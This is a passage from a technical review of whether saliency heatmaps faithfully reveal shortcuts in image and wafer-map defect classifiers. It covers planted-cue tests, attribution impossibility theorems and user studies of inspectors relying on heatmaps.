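One study replaced the labels on photographs of two similar bird species with random ones. It then altered every photograph with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. Nothing else in the photographs predicted the label, so a network could be accurate only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. In the heatmaps for these networks, nearly all of the value should fall on the altered region.

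None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP, which divides credit using game theory, did best. On average, it placed 69% of its value on the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. The heatmaps usually showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a missing watermark was just as informative. The values on the altered region did not rise consistently as training made the networks more accurate and thus more reliant on the alteration, except for SHAP's values for watermarks.

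Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers interpret a real classifier, they train another one that must use a known feature and check whether their heatmap method highlights that feature.

Newer work shows that heatmaps can reveal a planted cue when it is easy to see. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner. On images with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap fell on it 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point was still in that corner 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. This pattern could have alerted a user who had only unmarked images, though the square was conspicuous and always in the same place.

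*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for unknown shortcuts by grouping the heatmaps of many images, so that recurring patterns stand out. It then alters the highlighted regions to test whether this changes the network's performance. The method would suit detecting a camera fault that appears in hundreds of panel photographs, but a person still has to recognise that a pattern is not part of the defect.

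### A dry run for panel inspection

A display maker could run the same kind of test with its own photographs. The following design is a proposal, and no one has reported carrying it out.

The engineer collects 224 × 224 pixel photographs of scratches and particles. The planted cue is a 12 × 12 pixel square, slightly brighter than the panel and placed at random away from the defect. A fixed corner would be a poor choice because Grad-CAM might highlight that corner anyway. The engineer then trains three networks.

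| Network | Photographs with the mark | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A random half of each class | Correct |
| Shortcut | All scratches and no particles | Correct |
| Forced | All those with the label "scratch" and no others | Random |

The control network was trained on images with the mark, but the mark does not help it classify them. The shortcut network can use the mark, the defect or both, while the forced network has to use the mark.

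Before making heatmaps, the engineer adds the mark to new photographs of particles, removes it from photographs of scratches and counts how many predictions change. Few of the control network's predictions should change. If the forced network is no better than chance on new marked and unmarked photographs, the mark is too faint for it to learn, and its heatmaps can't be used to judge the method.

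| Network and photograph | Heatmap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Forced, with mark | Highlights the mark | The method can reveal marks of this kind |
| Forced, with mark | Highlights the defect | The method is misleading, because the defect did not predict the label |
| Control, with mark | Highlights the mark | The method raises false alarms |
| Shortcut, with mark | Highlights only the defect | The method missed the shortcut, if removing the mark changes the prediction |
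| Shortcut, without mark | Highlights only the defect | An engineer with only unmarked photographs would get no warning |

The mark covers 0.3% of the photograph, so a heatmap unaffected by the mark would place about 0.3% of its total value there. Grad-CAM's cells are much larger than the mark, so with that method the engineer should check whether the brightest cell is the one that contains the mark.

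The engineer could then make the mark fainter and add it to a smaller share of the scratches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied a planted patch in this way, using four frequencies. The most useful result would be the faintest mark that the network uses and the heatmap still shows. A good result would apply only to similar marks, because a method that finds a small square could still miss a change in focus or lighting that affects the whole photograph.

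### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some heatmaps cannot reliably show how a network would respond to changes in the image. The theorem applies to linear methods with the completeness property described earlier, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of one function per pixel, each pixel's heatmap value depends only on that pixel's function.

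For example, an engineer might want to know how the classifier's score would change if the only pixel in an image became slightly brighter. If the pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires its heatmap value to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0, which doesn't determine how the score would change above 1.

| Class score as the pixel goes from 0 to 1 | Heatmap value | Effect of brightening the pixel further, if the trend continues |
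|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Higher score |
| Rises to 1 by the halfway point, then stays level | 1 | None |
| Rises to 1.5 by the halfway point, then falls to 1 | 1 | Lower score |
| Falls from 0 to −0.5 by the halfway point, then rises to 0 | 0 | Higher score |

A value of 1 is compatible with all three effects, and a pixel with a value of 0 may still be relevant. The heatmap depends on the difference from the baseline, but the engineer wants to know about changes near the actual image.

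The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to decide between two ways in which the network might respond to changes in a pixel, and relies only on the heatmap. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user correctly identifies each kind of network, in the worst case. For any rule the user might follow,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip also achieves a total of 1.

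Other conditions must hold besides completeness and linearity. The pixel must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the range the user asks about. The possible networks must also be varied enough to combine any response near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks can generally do this.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that heatmaps of a particular trained classifier are wrong. Training might produce only networks for which heatmaps work. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. On images, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, but so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. These tests changed individual pixels, which may affect a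 network's output less than a whole scratch does.

The theorem also does not rule out several uses and methods. Plain gradients correctly show the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem does not apply to occlusion and Grad-CAM because they are not complete, though they have other faults. Integrated gradients correctly divide up the difference in output from the baseline, if that is what the engineer wants to know.

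Wafer maps may not meet the conditions, because the proof covers continuous inputs and each die has either passed or failed. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. Also, an engineer who asks what would happen if a failed die had passed is asking about the baseline value itself. Heatmaps of wafer maps can still mislead when dies interact. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$, setting either input to the baseline would lower the output by twice that input's heatmap value.

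*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, checked with the Lean software, for strongly correlated features. No ranking of such features can be both faithful to each network and stable across equally accurate networks, unless it leaves some features unranked. In the panel example, one network might use the mark and another the scratch. Using the same ranking for both would be wrong about one of them, while a faithful ranking may change whenever the factory retrains its classifier.

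Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the network many times to measure it. For example, an engineer who suspects that a mark on a panel affects the score for "scratch" could vary the mark's brightness in 20 steps and plot the score. This measures the network's response directly, but the engineer has to suspect the mark first.

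## What defect classifiers can learn besides the defect

In the tests with planted cues, the researchers chose the shortcut, but an engineer with a real classifier doesn't know which shortcuts the training data contained. One way to find out is to measure which image features other than the defect predict the label. If the classifier uses any of these features, a faithful heatmap must show it.

### Shared lots and duplicate maps

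Tolani took this approach with the 25,519 maps in WM-811K that carry one of the eight defect labels. The first task was to keep training and test data apart. Wafers from one lot often share a fault, so training a classifier on some of them gives it an unfair advantage on the rest. Jia and colleagues put all the wafers from a lot into the same training, validation or test set. *Learning Wafer Map Defects with a Channel-Attentive DenseNet and Dual Pooling* (Vishvajith, Gokularaman and colleagues, 2026) does the same. *Noise-Robust Wafer Map Defect Classification via CNN-ESN Hybrid Architecture* (Choi, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes a split that preserves the class proportions but does not mention lots, so its accuracy of 94.7% may be somewhat inflated.

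WM-811K's own split into training and test maps keeps lots apart, but Tolani found 92 maps that appeared in both parts, identical in every die. Tolani therefore grouped lots that shared a map. If lot 1 shares a map with lot 2, and lot 2 shares another with lot 3, all three lots form one group. Removing three pairs of identical maps with conflicting labels left 25,513 maps in 7,952 groups, and no group was split between training and test data.

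Wafers from different lots can still have the same layout, meaning the number and arrangement of their dies. Tolani allowed the same layouts in training and test data to measure how well the layout alone predicts the defect.

### Four versions of every wafer map

Tolani made three altered versions of each map. The first turns every failed die into a working one, so only the layout remains. The second keeps the number of failed dies but scatters them at random over the wafer. The third divides the wafer into eight rings of equal width and shuffles the failures only within each ring. Tolani then trained separate networks with the same design to classify each version, using three data splits and three random seeds, for a total of 36 training runs.

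The main score is macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the maps given that label that belong to the class, recall is the share of the class that gets the label, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the eight classes, so the 149 Near-full maps count as much as the 9,680 Edge-Ring maps. Guessing at random in proportion to the class sizes would give 0.125.

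| Version | Macro-F1 | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 0.383 | 0.366–0.399 | 55.2% |
| Failures shuffled over the wafer | 0.580 | 0.567–0.593 | 63.6% |
| Failures shuffled within rings | 0.744 | 0.734–0.753 | 79.3% |
| Original | 0.856 | 0.848–0.864 | 89.5% |

The networks scored three times as high as random guessing, even though their input contained no failed dies.

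| Class | Layout only | Shuffled over the wafer | Shuffled within rings | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-Ring | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Center | 0.723 | 0.710 | 0.917 | 0.955 |
| Edge-Loc | 0.344 | 0.462 | 0.706 | 0.851 |
| Donut | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Random | 0.287 | 0.602 | 0.754 | 0.893 |
| Loc | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.766 |
| Scratch | 0.207 | 0.276 | 0.348 | 0.699 |
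| Near-full | 0.051 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.889 |

The most surprising result is for Edge-Ring, where the layout alone gave an F1 of 0.900, against 0.972 for the original maps. How common the class is explains only part of that score, since labelling every map Edge-Ring would give 0.55. Tolani suggests that the process for some layouts is prone to certain defects, and also calls the link between layout and defect a possible shortcut. A machine that was faulty while the factory happened to be making one product would produce the same link in the data. Either way, the link might not hold for a new product or in another factory.

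For Near-full, the number of failures is nearly all that matters. The score rose from 0.051 to 0.948 when the networks had access to the number of failed dies, and it was lower on the original maps, at 0.889. Tolani thinks shuffling may have made the maps more uniform and so easier to recognise, but the class is so small that the difference between 0.948 and 0.889 could be chance. Shuffling had no effect on 14 of the 149 maps in the class, because every die in them had failed.

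The score for Scratch depends on the exact arrangement. Shuffling within rings breaks up the line, and the score fell from 0.699 on the original maps to 0.348.

Tolani interprets the successive gains in macro-F1 (0.197, 0.164 and 0.112) as the predictive value of the failure count, the distance from the centre and the exact position. But these features may depend on one another, as Tolani acknowledges, so adding them in another order could change the gains. The study also used only one dataset and one network design.

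### The experiment that is missing

These scores show what information predicts the label, but not what a network trained on the original maps uses, because each score comes from a different network. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) distinguishes "universal" predictive power, which is how well the best model could do with a set of features, from "model-based" predictive power, which is how much those features contribute to a given model's performance. Tolani estimated universal predictive power but concludes that such experiments can reveal whether "the underlying model used certain correlations", which is a claim about model-based predictive power.

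No network without the exact arrangement came close to 0.699 on Scratch, so the networks trained on original maps very probably used that arrangement. The Edge-Ring results don't support the same inference, because a network that sees the whole ring of failures could reach 0.972 either by ignoring the layout or by relying on it and using the failures only for the hard cases.

Which of these features a network learns depends partly on how easy each is to learn. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), small networks trained on artificial data relied more on an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 than on a harder one with 0.9. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that networks classifying photographs of birds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Nobody has measured whether a die layout is easier to learn than a ring of failures.

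The direct test would be to run a network trained on the original maps on altered maps, without retraining it. Reusing the three altered versions would be a problem because some of them are unlike anything in the network's training data. It was trained only on maps with defects, so its output for a wafer without failures could be arbitrary. This problem led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their networks. Shuffling also changes the correct label. A Center map with its failures scattered over the wafer shows a random pattern, so the label "Random" would be correct but counted as an error.

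An engineer could avoid much of this by transplanting the failed dies of an Edge-Ring map to the same relative positions on a layout that usually occurs with another class. If the network still predicts "Edge-Ring", the layout did not determine the label.

The reverse test keeps an Edge-Ring layout and gives it failures drawn from all maps, whatever their layout. If the engineer used only failures that normally occur on this layout, most of them would be rings, and even a network that ignores the layout would usually answer "Edge-Ring". In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the same choice, between drawing from all the data and drawing only from data that fits what is held fixed, for methods that divide credit using game theory. They argue that the right choice depends on the application. An engineer auditing a classifier needs the first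 option, which is true to the model.

Two studies of WM-811K come close to the missing experiment. In *Wafer map failure pattern classification using geometric transformation-invariant convolutional neural network*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary convolutional network on 6,400 maps. Its accuracy, averaged over 20 runs, fell from 82.5% to 77.8% when the test maps were rotated. Rotating a wafer changes neither the number of failures nor their distance from the centre, so a network that relied only on those two features would have kept its accuracy. This network evidently also used the positions of failures, including some tied to the wafer's orientation, which doesn't affect the label. The experiment provides little evidence about layouts, because Jeong and colleagues had removed the wafer background and kept only the failed dies.

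Choi and colleagues randomly switched dies from pass to fail or the reverse. When each die had a 1% chance of switching, the accuracy of their combined convolutional and recurrent network fell from 94.7% to 79.8%. The switches did not change the layout, so the network cannot have relied on layout alone. It is unclear whether the network could no longer recognize the patterns or made errors only because the stray failures were unfamiliar.

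### A bright rim on an Edge-Ring map

For Edge-Ring, a heatmap that is bright around the rim would not show whether the network uses the failed dies or the wafer's layout. Tolani centred each wafer map in a 160 × 160 pixel frame and, with few exceptions, did not resize it. A wafer with more dies therefore extends further out, and a network could recognise the layout from where the wafer ends. The failed dies of an Edge-Ring pattern are in the same place, so the heatmap fits both explanations. An expert would find it convincing, but here too, plausibility does not show that the network uses the failures.

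Altering the map can separate the two networks, provided that the engineer picks the right alteration.

| Change to the map | Edge-Ring score if the network uses the failures | Edge-Ring score if the network uses the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rim dies to background | Falls | Falls |
| Set the failed rim dies to "pass" | Falls | Stays the same |
| Move the failures to the rim of a layout typical of another class | Stays the same | Falls |

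The first row applies to the deletion test by Jia and colleagues, which set removed pixels to background. Rollout's good score on Edge-Ring maps is evidence that the network needed something at the rim, but the test erased both the failures and the wafer's outline, so we can't tell which one it needed.

Integrated gradients can hide the layout's contribution to the score. Suppose a network's score for Edge-Ring is 3, of which 2 comes from the layout and 1 from the failures. If the baseline is a faultless wafer with the same layout, its score is already 2, and the heatmap accounts for only the remaining 1. It shows a ring of failed dies and no trace of the layout, although the layout contributed twice as much. The engineer would notice this only by checking the baseline's score.

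It may be better to split the heatmap. Tolani's networks receive two numbers per pixel, one for whether there is a die and one for whether it failed. With an empty image as the baseline, integrated gradients give a separate heatmap for each number. A strong heatmap for the first would suggest that the network uses the layout, but would not prove it, because a network also has to find the edge of the wafer to tell that the failures are there.

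### Why a heatmap cannot show a count

The Near-full class raises a different difficulty. Suppose a wafer has 100 dies, $x_i$ is 1 if die $i$ failed and 0 if it passed, and a network labels the wafer Near-full when more than 70 dies have failed. Its score could be

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i - 70$$

with a positive score meaning Near-full. As with the counting classifier described earlier, the gradient is the same for every die, and integrated gradients with a faultless baseline copy the failed dies. Now change the 70 to 50. Both heatmaps stay exactly the same, but for a wafer with 60 failures the score changes from −10 to 10, and so does the label. The number that decides the matter does not belong to any die, so it has no place on the heatmap.

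*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and one constant, so a heatmap with $D$ numbers cannot summarise it. The paper also proves that no heatmap can both describe how a model responds near an image and account for the model's whole score.

Occlusion does no better on a clear case. If 90 dies have failed and the engineer covers ten of them with working dies, 80 failures remain. The label is still Near-full under either threshold, so a heatmap based on the label would be blank.

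The same applies to any property of the image as a whole, such as brightness or contrast. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, notes that heatmaps do not usually highlight such properties because these cannot be assigned to single pixels. Participants who saw heatmaps mentioned background and colour less often than those who did not. The paper recommends showing measures of the whole image next to the heatmap. For Near-full, it would be enough to add failures to a wafer a few at a time, plot the score and read off the number of failures at which the label changes.

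### Circuit patterns behind LCD defects

On a panel, the circuitry behind the defect corresponds to the die layout. *Cognitive Visual Inspection Service for LCD Manufacturing Industry* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes how this circuitry can mislead a classifier. In images from one production line over a limited period, the type of defect may correlate strongly with the product, perhaps because of a fault that the factory later repairs. Each product has its own circuit pattern, so the network "may be fooled" into relying on the pattern instead of the defect.

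To address this, Ding and colleagues showed the network what the background looks like without the defect. Software first finds the square of 224 × 224 pixels that contains the defect. Because the circuitry repeats, it can then find a clean square with the same pattern elsewhere in the photograph. Subtracting one square from the other gives an outline of the defect. They tried three kinds of extra input: the outline, the clean square in colour and the clean square in grey. They tested these on six products and more than 20 types of defect. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

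| Product | Defect image only | With outline | With clean square in colour | With clean square in grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.0 | 83.4 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| B | 85.1 | 86.9 | 88.7 | 89.7 |
| C | 84.4 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| U | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.9 | 84.1 |
| V | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| W | 78.0 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 83.5 |

The grey square raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points on every product and added about 40 to 50 milliseconds to the time per image. The gain is substantial, but it does not show that the network stopped relying on the background. Ding and colleagues hoped the network would learn to separate the defect from the circuitry, but if one network handles several products, a clean picture of the circuitry also makes the product easier to recognise. The test images were a tenth of the same data, so any link between product and defect would have held there too, and a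 network that relied more on that link would also have scored higher.

Two details support this worry. The outline, which marks the defect's exact location, helped the network much less than the clean square did. Ding and colleagues also note that the factory defines its categories by cause, so some types look very similar. When two defects look alike, the network could easily rely on the product to choose between them.

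The transplant test would also work here. The software already outlines the defects, so it could paste a scratch from one product onto the circuitry of another, supply the matching clean square, and check whether the label changes. Images from a later month, after the factory had repaired the fault, would also be a good test.

A heatmap would probably have been a poor substitute. Ding and colleagues used heatmaps from a simpler classifier to find defects in their training images, and the highlighted regions were sometimes much larger or smaller than the defects. If a region extends past the defect onto the circuitry, the network may be using the circuitry, or the heatmap may be coarse.

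### Faint differences across a whole photograph

Some cues are spread so thinly across an image that a pixel heatmap barely shows them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found one in anomaly detectors for industrial inspection, which learn only from faultless products and have no defect classes. The paper tested them on images of five kinds of product from MVTec AD, including bottles, pills and wood. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner.

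The simplest detector compares a photograph with similar faultless ones, pixel by pixel. For one faultless photograph, the distance is

$$\|x - u\|^2 = \sum_i (x_i - u_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ and $u_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ in the two photographs. The detector raises an alarm if the distance to the nearest photographs is too large. This crude method did surprisingly well, with an average F1 of 0.92.

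Kauffmann and colleagues used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to find out why. The heatmaps lay mostly on the defects, but some of the score came from the background. To examine the background's share, they added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back again. This leaves the score unchanged but lets the method divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. The background's share came mostly from high frequencies, which had nothing to do with the defects.

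To test this, the researchers changed how they shrank the photographs. Their original method picked single pixels and kept such fine detail, while the new one smoothed it away. The new images were of higher quality, but the average F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

In an invented example, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has a defect of 100 pixels, each of which differs from the faultless photograph by 1. The other 50,000 or so pixels differ by 0.05. The defect adds 100 to the squared distance and the background adds 125, so the total is 225, and a detector with a threshold of 150 raises an alarm. On the heatmap, each defect pixel is 400 times as bright as a background pixel, so an inspector sees only the defect, yet the background accounts for more than half of the score. If smoothing halves the background differences, their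 contribution drops to 31 and the total to 131, and the detector misses the defect even though the defect has not changed.

The change also lowered the F1 of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a pretrained network, from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images first prevented most of the drop. With the blur, the simple detector scored 0.94 before the change and 0.93 after it, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96.

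The pixel heatmap would have reassured most inspectors here, and it was right about the defect's location. The researchers found the fault by looking at frequencies and then changing the images to check what they had found. They also had an easy case, since the simple detector's score is built from differences at single pixels. An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared heatmaps with defects that people had marked and found that every detector it studied was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. That comparison would miss much of a cue this faint.

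A classifier can also inherit misleading cues from a pretrained network. Kauffmann and colleagues studied PubMedCLIP, a medical network that converts X-rays into features other classifiers can use. A COVID-19 classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the healthy cases from one of its two image sources. Kauffmann and colleagues used a variant of relevance propagation that explains why a network treats two images as similar, and found that PubMedCLIP was matching text printed on the X-rays. Inspection images can also contain printed text, such as a scale bar or a product code, so a factory that builds on a pretrained network should check whether masking the text changes the predicted defect.

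## Whether heatmaps improve inspectors' decisions

A faithful heatmap that exposes a shortcut helps the engineer who maintains the classifier. But an inspector deciding whether to scrap a panel needs to find the defect, and might do better with an unfaithful heatmap that highlights it. Researchers therefore have to measure usefulness separately from faithfulness, by comparing how often people decide correctly with and without the heatmap.

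People can misuse an AI's advice by accepting it when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or by rejecting it when it is right. A useful heatmap would reduce at least one of these mistakes without increasing the other.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

The strongest evidence from a factory concerns printed circuit boards. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with workers at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographed boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. The screen also showed a faultless board for reference and an AI score from 0 (defective) to 100 (faultless). The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Of the 48 workers in the analysis, 22 saw the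 score without a heatmap and 26 saw both.

Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two shares: faultless boards approved and defective boards rejected.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI calls accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI calls overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
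| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points and did not slow the workers down. In the published version, Senoner and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0 points. They excluded eight workers, six of whom had run out of time. Five of those six had worked without the heatmap. With all 56 workers included, the gain was 8.1 points.

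The AI was wrong about only five boards, so the higher rate of overruling its mistakes amounts to about half a board per worker. Most of the gain came from the 195 boards that the AI had judged correctly. Workers without a heatmap overruled it on about 13 of these, while workers with a heatmap did so on about 3.

Workers who had only the AI's score would have done better, on average, by always following it. The heatmap mainly brought workers up to the AI's level. Of the 26 workers who had the heatmap, 19 outperformed the AI, but the average for all 26 was only 0.7 points higher than the AI's.

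A likely reason is that the heatmap made the score easy to check. A worker who sees a score of 60 and no heatmap has to search the whole board and may approve it after finding nothing. With a heatmap, the worker can compare one spot with the reference picture.

An online version of the experiment supports this explanation. Senoner and colleagues showed the same boards to 430 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% with no AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. The heatmap helped them almost as much as the factory workers. Few of them had the experience with circuit boards to judge the AI's reasons, but they could still look at the areas the heatmap highlighted and compare.

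### Anomaly maps as decision aids

The heatmaps in the factory were anomaly maps. The software measured how closely a new board resembled 200 photographs of faultless boards, 50 for each of the four types. It used structural similarity, which Adebayo and colleagues also used to compare heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues do not describe a neural network for this task.

In its usual form, structural similarity is an average over many small windows of the image:

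$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w=1}^{N} s_w$$

Here $s_w$ is the similarity in window $w$. A map of $1 - s_w$ shows exactly how much each window lowered the score, so it is faithful by construction. Senoner and colleagues do not state whether their heatmaps used the same windows as the score, but the heatmaps and the score both measured deviation from a faultless board. In this system, showing where the board is abnormal therefore nearly explains why its score is low.

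These questions can have different answers for a network that names types of defect. The Siemens experiment did not test whether a heatmap can reveal why a network chose one type over another, and the workers only had to accept or reject the board, not name the defect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of how well 128 people felt they understood such heatmaps and how much they trusted them, includes a circuit-board heatmap of this kind. Participants read in the accompanying text that the heatmap shows where the anomaly is, but not its cause or type.

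The result is therefore good evidence that pointing a worker to a suspicious place helps. How well this applies to display and chip factories depends on whether the reviewer already knows where to look. A hairline scratch on a large panel is easy to miss, so showing its location could help, as it did on circuit boards. At Infineon, an optical tool flags the spot before the microscope photographs it, and a wafer map already shows which dies failed. Those reviewers need to know the type of defect, so showing them its location may add little.

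Defects were also unusually common in the experiment, at 14% of the boards. Both groups saw the same boards, so the comparison is fair, but the gain could be larger or smaller on a line where one product in a thousand is defective.

### Radiologists with Grad-CAM

Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment that is closer to the usual way of explaining a defect classifier. It used a convolutional network, DenseNet121, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM. In the experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw the network's score, and 52 also saw the heatmaps.

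| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI calls accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong AI calls overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 8.3. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, as the heatmap did not help the radiologists find more lesions.

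Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong calls, the opposite of what happened at Siemens. In the preprint, Senoner and colleagues report a significance test for how often radiologists accepted the AI's correct calls, but none for this difference. The AI was again wrong about only five images, so the gap is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. A rough calculation that treats the 565 judgements of those five X-rays as independent gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the gap may be due to chance.

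If the gap is real, the heatmaps may simply have made radiologists agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI classified 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly, so extra agreement would raise accuracy even if the heatmaps showed nothing about how the network reached its answers. A third group shown heatmaps from other X-rays would have tested this. Senoner and colleagues checked that the Grad-CAM heatmaps resembled those from DeepLIFT (an average correlation of 0.92) and layer-wise relevance propagation (0.63), but methods can produce similar heatmaps without being faithful.

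### A red box on the wrong chocolate bar

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested deliberately misplaced highlights. Volunteers from a university pool looked for a damaged bar in pictures of a mould with 81 chocolate bars. A simulated AI indicated whether the mould was faulty, and in half of the experiment a red box, which the researchers had placed by hand, also marked the supposed fault. They ran the experiment twice with 30 people each time, using only fractures, the hardest fault to see, in the second. The table shows how often people made the wrong decision in the second experiment.

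| Situation | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the fault, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI finds the fault, box on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI misses the fault, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| AI raises a false alarm, box on an intact bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The error rate across all trials fell from 24.3% to 12.5% because most boxes were in the right place.

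In the second row, the AI was right that the mould was faulty, so the harm came from people rejecting good advice rather than over-relying on it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the box, spent less time searching the rest of the mould (1.6 seconds, down from 2.6) and looked at the real fault in only 53.6% of trials, down from 74.9%. Many apparently saw that the marked bar was intact and decided that the AI was mistaken.

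The same could happen with a faithful heatmap. If the classifier that relies on the camera band correctly labels a panel "scratch" and the heatmap highlights the band, an inspector who finds nothing wrong there might pass the scratched panel.

Factory staff may be prone to this mistake. Operators often don't distinguish an AI from its explanation, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025. It advises developers to evaluate the AI's performance and the explanation's accuracy separately. The chocolate experiment has limits, since its participants were not inspectors and two thirds of the moulds were faulty.

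### Convincing heatmaps for wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied whether people can use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

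Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs of birds believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For everyday objects, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. People's confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap coincided with the object.

In a harder task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right about the bird, but only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was wrong, which is when a reviewer would most need the heatmaps.

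The study shows that people could not reliably reject wrong predictions when they had Grad-CAM heatmaps. It does not show whether the heatmaps caused them to believe those predictions, or how they would have done with only a label, because it had no group without heatmaps. The class names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge by. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

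### Learning to predict a classifier

An engineer may want a heatmap to show how a classifier will behave on new images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's answers, using 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. One group had no heatmaps, and another had maps that highlighted visually conspicuous areas without taking the classifier into account.

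The first of three classifiers told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second told two plant families apart by their leaves, and the third often confused two species of fox. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's answer in the last test.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
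| Conspicuous areas | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three tests, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with foxes. The map of conspicuous areas did not significantly help with any classifier, so the gains did not come merely from seeing a coloured map.

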